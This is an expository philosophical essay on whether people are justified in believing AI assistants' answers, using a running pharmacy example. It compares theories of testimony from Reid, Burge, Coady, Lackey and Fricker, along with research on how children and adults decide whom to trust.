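# Justified trust in what AI assistants say, when trust was learned from people

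## How people come to believe what others tell them

Philosophers use the word "testimony" to mean telling someone that something is so, in a way that invites them to believe it on the teller's word. People know their own birthdays by testimony, as well as most of what they know about history, geography and medicine. Until recently, testimony always came from people, either directly or through things like books and broadcasts. Now a good deal of it comes from AI assistants, which answer questions in ordinary language and are built on large language models (programs that learn to produce text by processing huge amounts of it). Whether a person is justified in believing such an answer depends partly on how the assistants work and partly on habits of trust that people formed by dealing with one another.

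Suppose a woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure has just been prescribed an antibiotic, and she asks her pharmacist whether she can take the two together. The pharmacist looks at both boxes and says yes. If the woman asks an AI assistant instead, the reply is also yes, with three sentences on how the liver breaks down each drug. In both cases, she believes the answer without checking it.

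At the pharmacy, she relies on many things she would hardly mention if asked: the counter and the white coat, the licence behind them, the glance at the boxes, and a vague sense that someone who gave wrong answers about medicines would not keep the job. At home, she relies on the AI assistant's answer itself, which is clear, specific and unhesitating, on the assistant's name, and perhaps on some months of earlier answers that seemed good. She may also be relying, without noticing, on a lifetime of dealing with people like the pharmacist, who could explain the liver only because they had studied it.

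### Justification, defeaters and the good informant

A belief is justified when a person has a basis that makes it reasonable to hold, so a belief can be true by luck without being justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* opens with two cases. In the first, a fan hears that his team won last night from a friend he knows to be a highly reliable sports reporter, and he is clearly justified in believing it. In the second, he hears the same from a stranger. He has no reason to doubt the stranger but doesn't know how reliable the stranger is, and it is much less clear whether he is justified. Reductionists and non-reductionists disagree about the second case, because reductionists require positive reasons to think a source reliable, while non-reductionists require only that there be no reason for doubt.

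They agree about defeaters, which are reasons that cancel the justification for a belief. If the woman at the counter notices that the pharmacist has picked up somebody else's boxes, her belief is no longer justified, even if the answer happens to be right. A defeater doesn't have to be true. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, an eye doctor who is usually right mistakenly tells a patient that her drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours. The patient ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park and believes it is there. She is right, and her eyes are working normally, but her belief is not justified because she had good reason to doubt them. A further reason can defeat the defeater. If the doctor had then told her that the bottle held plain water, she would have been justified in believing in the badger again.

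Most defeaters for testimony, or reasons to doubt what a speaker says, suggest either that she does not mean it or that she does not know what she is talking about. The standard claim is therefore that a trustworthy informant must be both sincere, saying only what she believes, and competent, likely to be right about the matter in question. The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, points out that hearers have to judge competence and sincerity on the spot, and that they need social stereotypes as shortcuts. These shortcuts can help or mislead. An accent alone can lead a hearer to give a speaker more credibility than she deserves, or less, especially when the two people meet only once.

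Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, replace Fricker's sincerity with benevolence: an informant must have genuine information and must intend to share it with this audience. Whether to trust someone therefore depends on the topic and the circumstances. In their example, Joan is generally trustworthy about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), a framework for professional uses of AI, pairs competence with "audience-orientation", meaning responsiveness to the needs and vulnerabilities of those who depend on the source. The framework can apply both to a language model without attributing beliefs or intentions to it. It also requires more for competence than a high rate of right answers. A competent source can tell where it stops being reliable and says so, like a pharmacist who says she had better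 ring the doctor.

A thermometer is a useful source of information, but it is neither sincere nor insincere. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses a distinction, which Fricker drew from the philosopher Edward Craig, between informants, whose word people treat as testimony, and mere sources of information, such as thermometers or database queries. According to the paper, people treat AI systems as informants when the subject is facts or analysis. The woman at home behaves this way when she asks a question and believes the reply because it is the reply. The psychology of trust can provide evidence about whether she should believe it, but cannot settle the question.

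### How people learn whom to believe

Small children are less gullible than many adults suppose. According to a survey of the research by Sperber and colleagues, children notice at sixteen months when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and by two they often try to correct statements they think are false. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate and informants who are kind, even if they know of that kindness only from what others have told them. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic experiment. A child watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. Both people then offer a name for a new object, and preschoolers tend to accept the name given by the person who was right before.

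Besides accuracy, preschoolers go by a speaker's attractiveness, group membership and age, according to *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*. Confidence also sways them, at least at first. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, found that 96 four- and five-year-olds preferred a confident speaker to a hesitant one. But when the confident speaker had been wrong before and the hesitant one right, the older children were more inclined than the younger to side with the hesitant one.

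Tracking accuracy works only for a child who already knows some of the answers. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* (Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro, 2026) tested how children judge speakers when they know none. Children aged four to eleven watched a rabbit and a cow explain invented words. One animal said that "a dibleur is a dibleur", which is certain to be true but uninformative. The other said that a dibleur is a bird, which is informative but might be false. Of 114 children, 98 judged the informative animal better at explaining, and the children also went on to prefer its names for unfamiliar objects. The preference reversed when the informative animal said plainly false things about birds and shoes. In a second study, 159 children were asked which of two speakers knew more. They chose the one who said that dibleurs are birds with a very long yellow beak over the one who said only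 that they are birds. They mostly chose the more informative speaker even when the two contradicted each other and nothing showed who was right. The researchers call this the quantity-competence presumption, the assumption that, other things being equal, whoever tells more knows more.

Children already trust talking machines. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had children aged four to six choose whether a voice assistant, such as Alexa or Siri, or another child was the better source on questions like how fish breathe under water. A second experiment replaced the other child with a teacher. The children preferred the assistant in both experiments. Preferring it to another young child is reasonable, but surprisingly, on the first question in that experiment, the preference was no stronger when the assistant's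 explanation was real than when it was circular. An experimenter read out both explanations and the assistant appeared only as a photograph, so a synthetic voice cannot account for the result. The children may have trusted the assistant because of its reputation.

The deception researcher Timothy Levine, in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, holds that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that without a trigger they don't consider that the speaker might be lying. His view grew out of an experiment that he and Steve McCornack published in 1990. They tried to make people suspicious, but even the most suspicious group still leaned towards belief. Levine at first attributed this to lazy thinking. He now regards believing by default as a good policy, because most people are honest most of the time and because communication could not work otherwise. In *When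 to believe lies*, he asks the reader to imagine having to assess the truth of every piece of incoming information, which nobody could do. People who do try to sort lies from truths as they hear them are barely better at it than chance.

According to *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, a commentary written from the standpoint of truth-default theory, trust is beneficial when most people are honest and being fooled does little harm. The woman's question at the pharmacy meets only the first condition, because a wrong answer about her medicines could make her ill.

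Sperber and colleagues doubt that the default is as deep as Levine claims. They ask how people could recognise occasions for suspicion if they were not already keeping some watch. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where people don't expect a collision but still follow each other's movements, mostly without being aware of it, and pay closer attention when somebody lurches. They call this kind of watch on what others say epistemic vigilance. It covers both the source and the content, which the hearer tests against what she already believes. On their view, she has to provisionally treat a claim as if she were going to accept it just to work out what the speaker means, which is easy to mistake for believing it.

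The disagreement centres on an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, on whose work Levine draws. Gilbert gave people sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When he distracted them during the signal, they tended later to remember the false sentences as true, as if belief came first and doubt needed extra effort. But it makes no difference to anyone if a Monishna is not a star. When Uri Hasson and two colleagues repeated the experiment in 2005 with sentences whose falsehood would matter, like "Patrick is a good father", people no longer accepted them automatically. This counts strongly against the idea that the mind believes first whatever the subject. It is still consistent with the simpler observation that people usually end up believing what they hear, and it gives some reason to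 expect them to take more care over claims about medicines than over claims that don't affect them. How much care they take will still depend on whether anything in the exchange looks wrong to them.

### What keeps ordinary trust roughly safe

Believing people by default would be a poor habit if speakers could mislead without consequence. Among people who meet repeatedly, someone who misinforms others for a quick gain damages her reputation, and Sperber and colleagues argue that over time this harm can outweigh the gain. Reputations are less dependable at a distance, because they spread among people who cannot check them and who often accept them only because everyone else does. Institutions partly make up for this. Doctors count as experts because they have shown their competence to people with more expertise, and because there are penalties for falsely claiming a qualification. A pharmacist's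 licence likewise gives a customer who has never met her a reason to trust her.

Along with reputation, the risk of blame makes speakers more careful. A person who asserts something commits herself to its being genuine information, and if it turns out false, others can complain, stop asking her, or take her to court. The interests of speaker and hearer also seldom coincide exactly, as Sperber and colleagues remark, but they overlap a good deal. A pharmacist, for example, has nothing to gain from a customer's bad reaction. When interests diverge, as with Joan and her prints, people generally know to listen more critically.

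The remaining safeguard is that fluent, detailed talk about a subject usually takes some knowledge of it. Bernard and colleagues give several reasons why the children's presumption tends to come out right among people. A helpful speaker shares what she knows, so one who shares little probably knows little. People can fairly easily put together a detailed, consistent story about a subject they know, but find it hard with one they don't. Every added detail is also another way of being wrong. If one speaker says a dibleur is a bird and another says it is a bird with a yellow beak, both are wrong if it is not a bird, but only the second is wrong if it is a bird with a black beak. Some people do bluff, but bluffing at length about drug metabolism in front of someone who may know better is difficult and risky, and most people do not try it.

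### How an AI assistant produces an answer

An AI assistant of late 2026 starts out as a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. A company trains it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of books, web pages and computer code. Predicting well takes a great deal of information about the world, so the numbers come to encode much of what the texts contain, including pharmacology. The resulting network can continue almost any text in almost any style, including text that is mistaken, so the company trains it further on feedback. People, and other models that apply written guidelines, compare or grade sample answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check and grade the answers automatically. This training makes the kinds of answer that earned high grades more likely. Much of an assistant's helpful manner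 comes from this stage, and so does some of its accuracy, to the extent that the graders could tell right answers from ones that only looked right.

When the woman types her question, the model builds its reply piece by piece, each piece depending on all the text before it. Often it first generates working text, which developers call reasoning, where it breaks the problem into parts, tries an approach and sometimes corrects a mistake. The user may see only a summary of this text, or none of it. Many assistants can also use tools to search the web, query a drug database or run a calculation, and the results are added to the text the model uses to write its reply. An answer about two medicines may therefore draw on a page fetched a few seconds earlier, on what the model retained from training, or on both. Unless the answer includes links, the user may not be able to tell which.

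Robin Hill, writing in Communications of the ACM, set aside how chatbots process text and considered them simply as products of huge amounts of it. Seen this way, an answer at least reflects what many people say on a topic, which is useful if those people are varied and what they say makes sense together. Hill added that restricted input or hand-coding might weaken this. Feedback and tools now also shape the answers, and can make them better than what the crowd says or just different from it, so comparing a chatbot to a crowd no longer helps a user much.

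### Which safeguards carry over

The link between fluency and knowledge changes most when the speaker is a machine. A model may have learned a lot about common drugs and very little about a rare one, yet write equally fluently about both. A pharmacist who was bluffing would have to work to invent the details, but a model can generate them as easily as any other text. Bernard and colleagues note that language models can therefore seem highly competent before anyone has checked their accuracy, and that this may contribute to people seeing them as "super-informants". Fluency may still be some evidence of a model's knowledge, because training that makes a model more fluent often makes it more accurate too, but the strength of that evidence needs to be measured rather than assumed.

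AI assistants have reputations too, but these work differently from people's. The reputation belongs to the product, and the company may replace the underlying model several times a year while keeping the same name. A bad answer given to one person in private doesn't spread through local gossip. However, testers can put the same thousand questions to a model and publish its score, which nobody does with a neighbourhood pharmacist. These tests can partly substitute for a good reputation when a user knows about them and is asking a similar question.

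An AI assistant has no licence to lose, so blame for its mistakes moves to the company that sells it, which can lose customers or be sued. Feedback training has one of the effects that blame has among people: it makes the kinds of answer that graders marked down less likely in future. But that training takes place before the conversation and depends on the graders' judgments. The woman with the two medicines has no influence on it unless the company later trains on what she reports.

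The company behind an assistant wants the user to come back, which mostly gives it reason to provide right answers and sometimes pleasant ones. A shop is in a similar position. Sperber and colleagues think that people need vigilance above all against speakers who stand to gain by deceiving them. The larger difference from trusting people is that when an assistant gets a drug interaction wrong, there is usually no such motive, and so no sign of one to put the user on guard. In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) applies his theory to this situation, starting from students who used references that an AI system had invented. He argues that people do not consider whether what they read is true unless something triggers them to, and an invented reference looks just like a real one until somebody tries to find it.

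There are three main views on whether the woman at home may trust the assistant. The first is that the default trust people give each other extends to AI, so she may believe the assistant unless she has a reason to doubt it. The second is that she needs evidence that the assistant is reliable on the kind of question she asked. The third is that trust requires a speaker who can be held responsible for what they say, as the pharmacist can but the assistant cannot. These views disagree about whether an AI's sincerity matters, whether the signs of competence people learned to look for in each other are reliable for AI, and whether people can correct their trust through experience.

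## The view that ordinary default trust extends to AI

Non-reductionists hold that the woman with the blood-pressure tablets may believe her pharmacist unless she has a reason for doubt. The simplest way to justify believing an AI assistant is to say that the same permission covers its answers. Whether it does depends on where the permission comes from, which its defenders have explained in quite different ways.

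### Why people may believe what they hear

The oldest explanation comes from Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Reid thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his view, they also have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. Reid compared believing other people to believing the senses. People believe there is a table in front of them without first proving that their eyes are reliable, and whatever excuses them from that proof should also excuse them from proving that other people are reliable before believing what they say.

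C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992) argues that nobody could collect the evidence a reductionist asks for. Suppose someone wants to establish, without taking anybody's word for it, that people generally tell the truth. She can check what Alice told her by asking Bill, but then she needs to know whether Bill is reliable. If she asks Carly about Bill, she needs to know the same about Carly, and so on until she either comes back to Alice or needs an endless line of witnesses. She could check the facts in person, but nobody has time to confirm more than a tiny part of history, medicine and biology. If justified belief required such evidence, people would hardly ever be justified in believing what they hear. Coady thinks it more sensible to drop the requirement.

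Many reductionists now require only reasons to think that this speaker is reliable about this matter on this occasion. Even that seems too much to ask of a three-year-old, who hasn't lived long enough to check up on her parents, and the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker exempts small children for that reason. The requirement also seems too strict for some adults. A traveller who has just arrived in a foreign country asks a stranger for directions to her hotel and hears that it is three blocks down the road. She seems justified in believing this, though she knows next to nothing about the stranger or about how honestly people there answer such questions. Some reductionists reply that the situation gives her evidence.

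These arguments do not carry over to AI equally well. Coady's depends on the claim that people cannot check testimony without relying on other testimony. But they can check what an AI assistant says without relying on AI, by ringing the pharmacist or reading the leaflet in the box. The leaflet is testimony too, but Coady's own view allows people to rely on testimony from one another. Someone could therefore believe people by default and require evidence before believing machines, without the circular reasoning Coady describes. This position would become harder to hold if AI systems wrote most of the leaflets. The traveller's case carries over better. If she asks an assistant the way to her hotel and gets the same answer a person would have given, she doesn't at first sight seem any worse off.

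### Burge's entitlement, and a computer that proved a theorem

The philosopher Tyler Burge gave the most detailed defence of default trust, beginning with his 1993 paper "Content Preservation". Under his Acceptance Principle, a person may accept as true anything that is presented as true and that she can understand, unless she has stronger reasons not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* sets out the argument in three steps, none of which mentions human beings: speech and writing are signs of thought, thought is a sign of a rational source, and one can rely on rational sources to present the truth.

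Burge calls the resulting permission an entitlement. He reserves the word "justification" for support by reasons, and *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of his collected papers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, stresses that a person can have an entitlement without being able to cite any reasons. In the ordinary, wider sense of the word, a belief with either kind of support is justified. On Graham's (2018) account in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, a person is entitled to a belief when she forms it through the normal use of an ability that is reliable in normal conditions. The ability has to be reliable, but she doesn't have to show that it is, and the belief can still be false.

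At first Burge also claimed that an entitlement to believe testimony could be a priori, meaning that sense experience adds nothing to its force. He later withdrew this claim because a hearer has to see or hear the words, and he came to think that perception always provides some of the support. Graham notes that Burge kept the rest of his view, including the part that matters for the woman at home, which is that a hearer doesn't need to argue from "she said so" to "it is so".

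In "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998), Burge extended the entitlement to a machine. His example was the four colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, which took more than a month. No one could check the result by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded in 1979 that mathematics had become partly experimental. In his view, belief in the theorem rested on a claim about equipment, namely that carefully written programs reliably output truths.

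Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, reconstruct Burge's answer, which starts from memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof recalls proving a lemma that morning. She continues from the lemma without testing her memory, and her published proof won't include a premise about how reliable her memory is. Burge calls memory a rational resource, meaning that it is part of reasoning itself, and holds that "resources for rationality are, other things equal, to be believed". A thermometer is not a rational resource, because trusting one goes beyond reasoning.

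Burge next argues that Appel and Haken's program was also a rational resource. It worked through the cases as they would have done, only faster and without tiring, and at any moment they could in principle say which case it was on and what it was checking. It did their reasoning for them, so they were entitled to believe the printout. News of a hardware fault would have cancelled that entitlement, but they didn't need evidence that there was no fault. People had tested the machine to make sure it carried out the procedure, but in Burge's view those tests were no more a premise of the proof than a mathematician's good memory is a premise of hers.

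Duede and Davey accept this for the 1977 program but deny it for language models. Nobody can say what rules a trained network follows between question and answer, so nobody can say that it is doing the user's reasoning for her. Burge described a mathematical genius whose explanations are too obscure for anyone to follow. Others might come to believe the genius because of a long record of being right, but they would lack the entitlement that Appel and Haken had. Duede and Davey think a language model is in the same position. They propose having the model write its proof in a formal language, such as Lean, and checking it with a simple program that goes through the steps as a person would. The entitlement then attaches to the checker. They leave open whether anything similar could work outside mathematics, and no such checker exists for most questions about tablets.

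But their argument concerns purely rational knowledge, and the woman at home wants less than that. She couldn't follow her pharmacist's reasoning about liver enzymes either, and the Acceptance Principle doesn't require her to. Under the principle, her default trust depends on whether the words make sense and whether someone presents them as true, since these are signs of a rational source. A model's opacity therefore doesn't by itself exclude its answers from ordinary default trust. Whether they qualify depends on whether they are signs of a rational source in the same way as the pharmacist's words.

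### Whether a source can give knowledge it does not have

One natural view is that the pharmacist's customer comes to know that the two medicines are safe together because the pharmacist knows it. On this view, a source without knowledge has none to pass on. *The epistemological consequences of llms* (2025) argues that language models lack reflective knowledge, the kind that lets a knower see for herself why a claim is justified, and that passing on knowledge ultimately depends on it. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues instead that language models lack the ability to be cooperative speakers, which it considers necessary for passing on knowledge by assertion. It also points out that this is a requirement for speakers, whereas reductionists and non-reductionists disagree about hearers. A user might therefore meet all of non-reductionism's requirements for hearers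 and still not gain knowledge.

A closure principle says that someone who knows a premise and competently deduces a conclusion from it knows the conclusion too. A counter-closure principle says that someone can know a conclusion by deducing it from a premise only if she knew the premise. Applied to testimony, it says that a hearer can learn something from a speaker's word only if the speaker knew it. In a 2025 article in *Social Epistemology*, Baggio examines whether such principles prevent AI systems from giving users knowledge or understanding that the systems lack.

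A well-known case from the philosopher Ted Warfield gives reason to doubt the principle even for deduction. A speaker counts 53 people in the room and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. There are actually 52 people, because he counted someone twice. He still seems to know that he has enough handouts, although he inferred this from a false count.

Jennifer Lackey gives the best-known counterexample to the view that a speaker must know something for hearers to learn it from her. Stella, a devout Christian schoolteacher, is a creationist and does not believe that humans evolved. But she thinks she has a duty to teach whatever the evidence best supports, so she prepares her lessons from reliable library books and tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her pupils believe her and now seem to know this, although Stella can't know it because knowledge requires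 belief. Lackey concludes that what a speaker says matters more than what she believes, so hearers can learn from her if her statements are reliable.

A defender of the objection can answer that the knowledge came from the biologists and Stella merely passed it on to the class. An AI assistant might likewise pass on much of what it tells people, for instance from the pharmacologists who wrote the training texts to the woman at her kitchen table. This is harder to say of an answer that nobody wrote, such as one about two drugs that no page mentions together. If the woman gains knowledge from that answer, the model's processing must have generated it, so whether she does depends on whether that processing is reliable.

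The objection is in any case about knowledge, and a belief can be justified without being knowledge. If a customer believes a careful pharmacist on the one day the pharmacist is wrong, her belief is justified, though it is false and so isn't knowledge. We still need to explain why Stella's statements are reliable. They are reliable because of her sense of duty and the hours she spent in the library, and an assistant would need something else that makes its statements reliable.

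### Making room for machines among testifiers

Lackey herself does not count machines as testifiers, because she thinks testimony comes from persons. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind this common view: a testifier must intend to testify, must be someone others can assess as a rational and responsible agent (called "normative assessment" in the literature), and must be a possible object of trust.

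Philosophers have defended each of these assumptions. Elizabeth Fricker calls automatic announcements at railway stations "fake testimony" because no one is speaking, though she grants that a passenger who discovers this still has her basis for believing the train times. Sanford Goldberg observes that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or the way somebody used the program, not the computer. Annette Baier held that trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed. People rely on a bridge, for example, but it does not betray them if it collapses.

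Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, had already argued that the assistant fits poorly into the category of instruments. A driver who reads her fuel gauge relies on a physical chain from the tank to the needle, whereas the woman with the tablets has to assess what a sentence says. In the later paper Freiman therefore defines a new category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions. First, the output must state a proposition or allow the hearer to infer one. Second, an AI system must have generated and delivered it with no other person directly involved. Third, receiving it must feel to the hearer much like receiving testimony from a person. A defibrillator's recorded instructions fail the second condition, as does a brother's text message that a phone reads aloud. A health chatbot that draws on a database to report how many vaccine doses people have received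 meets it.

Freiman agrees that machines lack intentions, but replies that readers learn from Sylvia Plath's diaries, which she did not write for them. He adds that responsibility and trust can attach to the people and institutions behind a system, though he leaves open how to divide responsibility among them. Under his full definition, a person gains knowledge by AI-testimony if the three conditions hold and the proposition is true. However, the definition omits any requirement that the system be reliable, so a chatbot that guessed right about the tablets would give the woman knowledge. The category therefore identifies a kind of source without settling whether anyone should believe it. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, considers an in-between category unnecessary and defends AI testimony outright.

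Others start from how people already treat assistants. *The Inconsistency Critique* observes that users object to an assistant's answers, accept "I was mistaken" as a correction, and get annoyed when it is evasive, and that nobody treats a thermometer this way. The evidence is informal, drawn from what readers can notice about themselves and from how companies build assistants that apologise and correct themselves. The paper also acknowledges that some researchers and professionals consistently treat the output as data to verify. It argues that people who form beliefs from an assistant's answers are already treating it as an informant, and must do so consistently. An appeal to consistency suits the paper's purpose, which is to criticise people who accept AI answers about facts but dismiss whatever an AI says about its own inner states. But consistency is not enough to justify the woman's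 trust, because people can consistently treat a source as an informant and still be wrong to believe it.

In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) doubts that new definitions help much, and gives an example of how they can go wrong. A professor reads an essay that a student has plainly taken from a chatbot, and learns something from it about the Soviet media. This looks like an interesting case of learning from AI, but Freiman's definition may exclude it because a person was directly involved: the student chose the essay from several outputs. Bell would keep the word "testimony" as it is and reason about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, the way a scientist reasons with a model. He adapts three conditions for a good analogy from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. The human and the machine must share observable features, those features must produce the result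 in the human case, and no known difference between the two may undermine the analogy.

One of Bell's illustrations is an argument by the philosopher Amber Ross (2024). Laypeople are often right to defer to an expert even when they can't follow her reasoning, so opacity alone is no reason to refuse to defer to an AI system. Ross also adapts a condition for deferring. Among people, the condition is that the laypeople haven't done the reasoning themselves. For AI, it is that neither people nor more transparent models have performed the task at the scale planned for the opaque one. Bell considers such adjustments normal in modelling. When the first translation fails, one goes back to the human case and looks for what the translation left out.

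Bell's conditions show what the disagreement over default trust is about. If people may believe each other simply because most of what they say is right, then they may also believe an assistant most of whose answers are right. But the permission may also depend on speakers' sincerity, their relationships, or what they stand to lose by being wrong. Bell lists all of these among the human features that have no counterpart in AI. Anyone who wants to extend default trust to AI has to explain what a language model must be like for its outputs to justify belief. Bell concedes that the method is poorly suited to this question, since the answer depends on how developers trained and built the model.

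### The blogger and the aliens' notebook

Critics of non-reductionism say that it lets people believe too much even when the speaker is human. Elizabeth Fricker's example is an anonymous blog post that a reader happens to come across. The reader has no reason to doubt or believe the post, and it seems irresponsible to accept it. In Lackey's example, someone sees aliens drop a notebook that appears to be in English and says that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. She has no defeater, but she also has no idea whether aliens tell the truth, keep diaries, write fiction, or mean by "tiger" what she does. Believing the notebook would be irrational, and the critics conclude that hearers need positive reasons to believe what they are told.

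Some non-reductionists, including Goldberg and David Henderson, reply that the permission covers only hearers who are on the lookout for trouble. This handles the blogger case fairly well, because an alert reader knows that anyone can publish anything online, which is some reason for caution. It works less well for the notebook case, because being alert doesn't help a reader who has no idea what an alien's mistakes or lies would look like on paper.

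An AI assistant is much less foreign than the aliens. It learned its English from people's writing, so its words mean what they usually mean, and most users have seen it give many good answers. But users learned to sense when something is wrong by dealing with people, and that sense may not work on a machine that makes different mistakes or makes them in a different tone. The invented references that Levine discusses are an example.

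Many users also already have defeaters. If the woman has read that her assistant often goes wrong on rarely prescribed drugs, and hers is one of them, she loses her default permission to believe its answer about that drug, though she may keep it for questions about gardening. Merely knowing that assistants sometimes make mistakes doesn't cancel her justification, any more than knowing that pharmacists sometimes do. So the default view, properly applied, permits less trust than its critics fear. How much less depends on what the user has heard, and the view permits the most trust to users who have heard nothing.

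The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hybrid view on which the hearer needs only enough reasons of her own to make relying on the speaker not irrational, but the speaker must in fact be reliable. Months of good answers from an AI assistant might satisfy the first condition for a user, but the second depends on the assistant's actual reliability, however careful she is.

### When the speaker is not human

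The listener knows no more about the stranger in the street than about the aliens. The main difference is that the stranger is human, and that seems to be enough to make default trust sensible with the stranger and foolish with the aliens. Perhaps, then, the permission to trust by default applies only to human speakers, and not to machines.

Reid says almost explicitly that our tendency to believe others is safe because they tend to tell the truth. In a conversation with an AI assistant, only the user has such a tendency by nature. Burge's principle is broader, but his argument for it moves from words to thought and from thought to a rational source. A language model produces intelligible sentences whether or not it thinks. Bell presumes that current systems have no genuine mental states, but acknowledges that some philosophers are more optimistic. If they are right, Burge's argument may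 apply to AI unchanged. Otherwise, an assistant's sentence is mainly a sign that people have written similar sentences, and for a new combination of drugs that is a much weaker sign of truth.

The challenge also applies to entitlement as Graham describes it, which depends on an ability being reliable in normal conditions. People acquired their ability to learn from others' words by dealing with people, so the normal conditions presumably include human speakers. Someone who reaches for a coin at the bottom of a swimming pool will miss it at first because water bends the light, even though her eyes work properly. A person who trusts an AI answer may likewise be using a working ability in conditions where it isn't guaranteed to be reliable.

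The best reply is that a source's reliability matters, not how it became reliable. Upbringing and the risk of blame make people fairly truthful, and engineering might make a machine equally reliable. Appel and Haken's computer was reliable because people had designed it to be and had tested it. Grindrod, in *Computational Beliefs*, argues that beliefs people form from the output of machine-learning systems can be both justified and true. The examples given have the marks of successful belief: the source is reliable, the beliefs could not easily have been false (philosophers call this safety), and the person would not have held them if they had been false (sensitivity). If an assistant's answers about medicines led to beliefs like these, it would be hard to explain why it should matter that the answers did not come from a person.

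Anyone who gives this reply has to show several things. Training must make answers true, not just likely to win graders' approval. A model may also be less accurate on unusual questions, whereas a pharmacist doesn't become less honest when a customer asks about an unusual drug. A high average score across all questions would therefore not be enough to support permission to believe whatever the assistant says. The assistant would have to be reliable on about the same range of questions as the permission covers, or say that it doesn't know when a question falls outside the range where it is reliable. This reliability would also have to hold each time the model changes under the same product name.

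Suppose that someone does show all this for one assistant. Two neighbours take the same tablets. One uses that assistant, and the other uses an inferior imitation that looks identical and writes just as fluently. They ask the same question, get the same correct answer and believe it, and neither knows anything about the product she is using. On an account like Burge's, the first neighbour is entitled to her belief and the second isn't, though neither could tell which of them is entitled. Burge accepts this kind of result for perception, where a person's warrant depends on how well her eyes work, even if she knows nothing about how well they work. The result is harder to accept for assistants, because nobody can choose different eyes, but either neighbour could have spent ten minutes finding out how well her assistant answers questions about medicines. Appel and Haken left the tests of their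 computer out of the proof, but the computer had been tested.

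## The view that trust in AI must be earned by evidence

A reductionist would tell both neighbours to spend the ten minutes. Reductionists require the hearer to have positive reasons for believing what she is told, and those reasons must come in the end from what she has observed, remembered and worked out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes this as a relatively heavy burden on the hearer, because reductionists treat believing what one is told as something like drawing an inference. The burden can look excessive between people, but it looks more like ordinary prudence when the speaker is a new kind of machine. Still, it is hard to say what evidence a user could have and where she would get it.

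### From Hume to Elizabeth Fricker

David Hume gave the view its classic form in 1748. He thought that nothing in a report guarantees its truth, and that people believe witnesses because they have found by experience that what witnesses say is usually true. They also learn from experience when to be wary, for instance when witnesses contradict one another, have something to gain, hesitate, or insist too violently.

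Global reductionists apply this to testimony as a whole. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a friend tells someone that he has got a puppy. She may conclude that he has one if she has her own evidence that most people tend to say true things. Coady's argument about the endless line of witnesses is one objection to this version. Another is that testimony is too mixed to have a single level of reliability. People are very reliable about what music they like and much less reliable about politics, so a hearer can learn little about either from an average over both.

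Local reductionists require evidence only that this friend is reliable about his pets. The hearer may have known him for years, and whenever he announced a new pet, she could go and see it.

Elizabeth Fricker is the best-known local reductionist. In *Against Gullibility* (1994), she agrees with Coady that nobody can justify testimony as a whole from the outside, since everyone learned to speak, and formed most of their picture of the world, by trusting others. But she thinks nobody needs to. A hearer has to decide whether to believe one person about one thing, and she can have good evidence for that while taking for granted many other things people have told her. Fricker rejects the idea that a hearer may assume any speaker is trustworthy without assessing her, which she calls "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Everyone knows that false statements are quite common,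 especially on some subjects, so the mere fact that someone has said something is a poor reason to think it true.

Fricker defines a speaker as trustworthy about a particular statement if she makes it sincerely and is competent about it, meaning that it would be true if she sincerely asserted it. Someone who is often muddled can therefore be trustworthy about what he had for breakfast, and a careful person can be untrustworthy about a matter that upsets her.

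To find out, the hearer has to keep monitoring the speaker so that she would notice any signs of dishonesty or confusion, but she doesn't have to investigate her. Much of this monitoring is unconscious, and afterwards the hearer may be able to say only that the speaker "seemed perfectly normal". Fricker allows the hearer to start by assuming that the speaker is sincere, unless something suggests otherwise. The hearer may also start by assuming that the speaker is competent, but only on everyday matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own names, where they work, or what is on the table in front of them. On harder matters, such as drug interactions, she needs to know something about this speaker's abilities, which is why the licence and the white coat matter at the pharmacy.

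This is close to the view of non-reductionists who say that hearers must watch for reasons to doubt a speaker. Fricker thinks that anyone who accepts that condition has nearly given up the original view, because constantly watching for such reasons is hardly different from assessing the speaker.

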